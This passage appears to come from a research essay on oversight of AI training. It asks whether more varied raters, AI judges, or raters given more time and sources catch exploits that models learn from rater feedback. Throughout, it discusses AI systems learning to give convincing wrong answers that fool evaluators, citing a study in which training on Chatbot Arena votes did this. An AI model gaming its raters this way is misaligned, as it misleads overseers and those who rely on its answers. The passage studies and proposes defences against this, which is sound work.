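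Time and tools may matter more than who the raters are. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the correct answers, so people could answer the questions, but the evaluators had only three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments). For the programs, the answer key used an average of 34 tests, while the students wrote two or three. Ten students from ten countries running the same two tests would probably miss many of the same bugs, and one student with all 34 would catch most of them.

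This comparison is indirect, because the people without a time limit hadn't read the model's misleading arguments. None of these studies compared the errors of a more varied panel with those of a panel given more time or better tools. Such an experiment would be the best guide to how developers should spend their money.

### Adding AI judges

Combining people with AI judges also adds variety. Panels of only AI judges gain less, as Kohli found with nine judges. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4 percent.

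Better models don't solve this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more similar errors, as did models from the same developer. Using models with different designs may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built specifically to make decisions. The two kinds made errors on many of the same cases, and combining them brought only small gains.

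AI models' errors overlap less with people's than with one another's. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people and four AI models tried to identify synthetic images presented as legal evidence. The models' correctness on each image correlated at 0.66 to 0.84 with one another's, but at only 0.26 to 0.34 with people's. If the errors in two equally accurate judges' numerical ratings correlated similarly, averaging the ratings would reduce the error variance by about 12 percent at a correlation of 0.75 and by 35 percent at 0.30.

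The gain would be smaller if people were much less accurate than the models, and random errors in people's judgments may account for some of the low correlation. But people and AI judges seem to have some different tastes. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) compared seven AI judges with people's votes on Chatbot Arena. All seven weighted length differently from people, and in the same direction. Adding people to a panel of AI judges might therefore stop a trick that relies on length, while an eighth AI judge would probably make the same mistake as the others.

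### Testing a defense on new raters

Developers could test these defenses by checking whether answers that win over one set of raters also fool people who had no part in the training:

1. Collect questions with known answers that raters can't easily check in the time they have.
2. Train a system on one set of raters' judgments, and keep the wrong answers that it learns to give.
3. Collect wrong answers to the same questions from the system as it was before training, for comparison.
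4. Show both kinds to new raters from the same population, to raters of a different kind, and to raters from the original population who get more time, sources or tools.
5. For each group, measure how many more of the trained system's wrong answers people accept.

The new raters from the original population are essential because, without them, an exploit that worked only on the first raters' quirks would seem to fail because the second group was different. The table shows four possible results, with invented numbers for the increase in wrong answers that raters accept.

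| New raters, same population | Different kind of rater | Same population, better informed | What the result favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 pp | 6 pp | 22 pp | Recruiting that kind of rater |
| 24 pp | 22 pp | 6 pp | Better information for every rater |
| 24 pp | 23 pp | 22 pp | Checks that don't rely on these raters' judgment |
| 3 pp | 3 pp | 2 pp | More raters of the original kind |

Wen and colleagues trained on Chatbot Arena votes and tested with other people, which is close to what the first column describes. They didn't compare different kinds of evaluators or give some evaluators more time than others.

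The test also needs to record how often raters accept correct answers, because a group that rejects everything would otherwise look immune. It should also compare errors item by item, because combining two groups that each accept 40 percent of the wrong answers would still help if they accept different ones.

A small test could easily miss a useful difference. If raters accept about half the wrong answers, detecting a 24-percentage-point difference between two groups' increases takes about 140 judgments of each kind of answer in each group, and detecting an 8-point difference takes about 1,200. Both numbers would be higher if the same people judged many answers.

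Even if more varied raters clearly did better, that would show only that the new raters resist exploits learned from the original raters. They might still be fooled by exploits learned from a mixed pool. A full experiment would therefore train one system on the original raters, one on a mixed pool and one on better-informed raters, then compare how often each system's wrong answers fool new people.

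### When disagreement is a warning

Two randomly chosen raters will disagree about an exploit 50 percent of the time if it fools half of all raters, 42 percent of the time if it fools 70 percent, and less than 10 percent of the time if it fools 95 percent. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning sign for exploits that work on only some people, but a poor one for universal exploits.

Treating disagreement between raters as a warning sign produces many false alarms on questions of value. Raters in the DICES dataset agreed only weakly, scoring 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, according to *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025). A developer who investigated every dispute would have to review much of the dataset. AI can help choose which items to send to a more varied pool of raters. Saakyan and colleagues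 found that language models could pick out items on which cultural groups disagreed, but couldn't reliably stand in for the raters.

On factual questions, the most useful disagreement is between raters who had different amounts of time and different access to sources. Suppose 80 percent of people accept an answer after three minutes, but only 30 percent of similar people accept it after half an hour with the sources. The answer is probably more convincing than it should be. A developer could run this comparison on a small random sample of answers and look for types that regularly lose support after the longer check.
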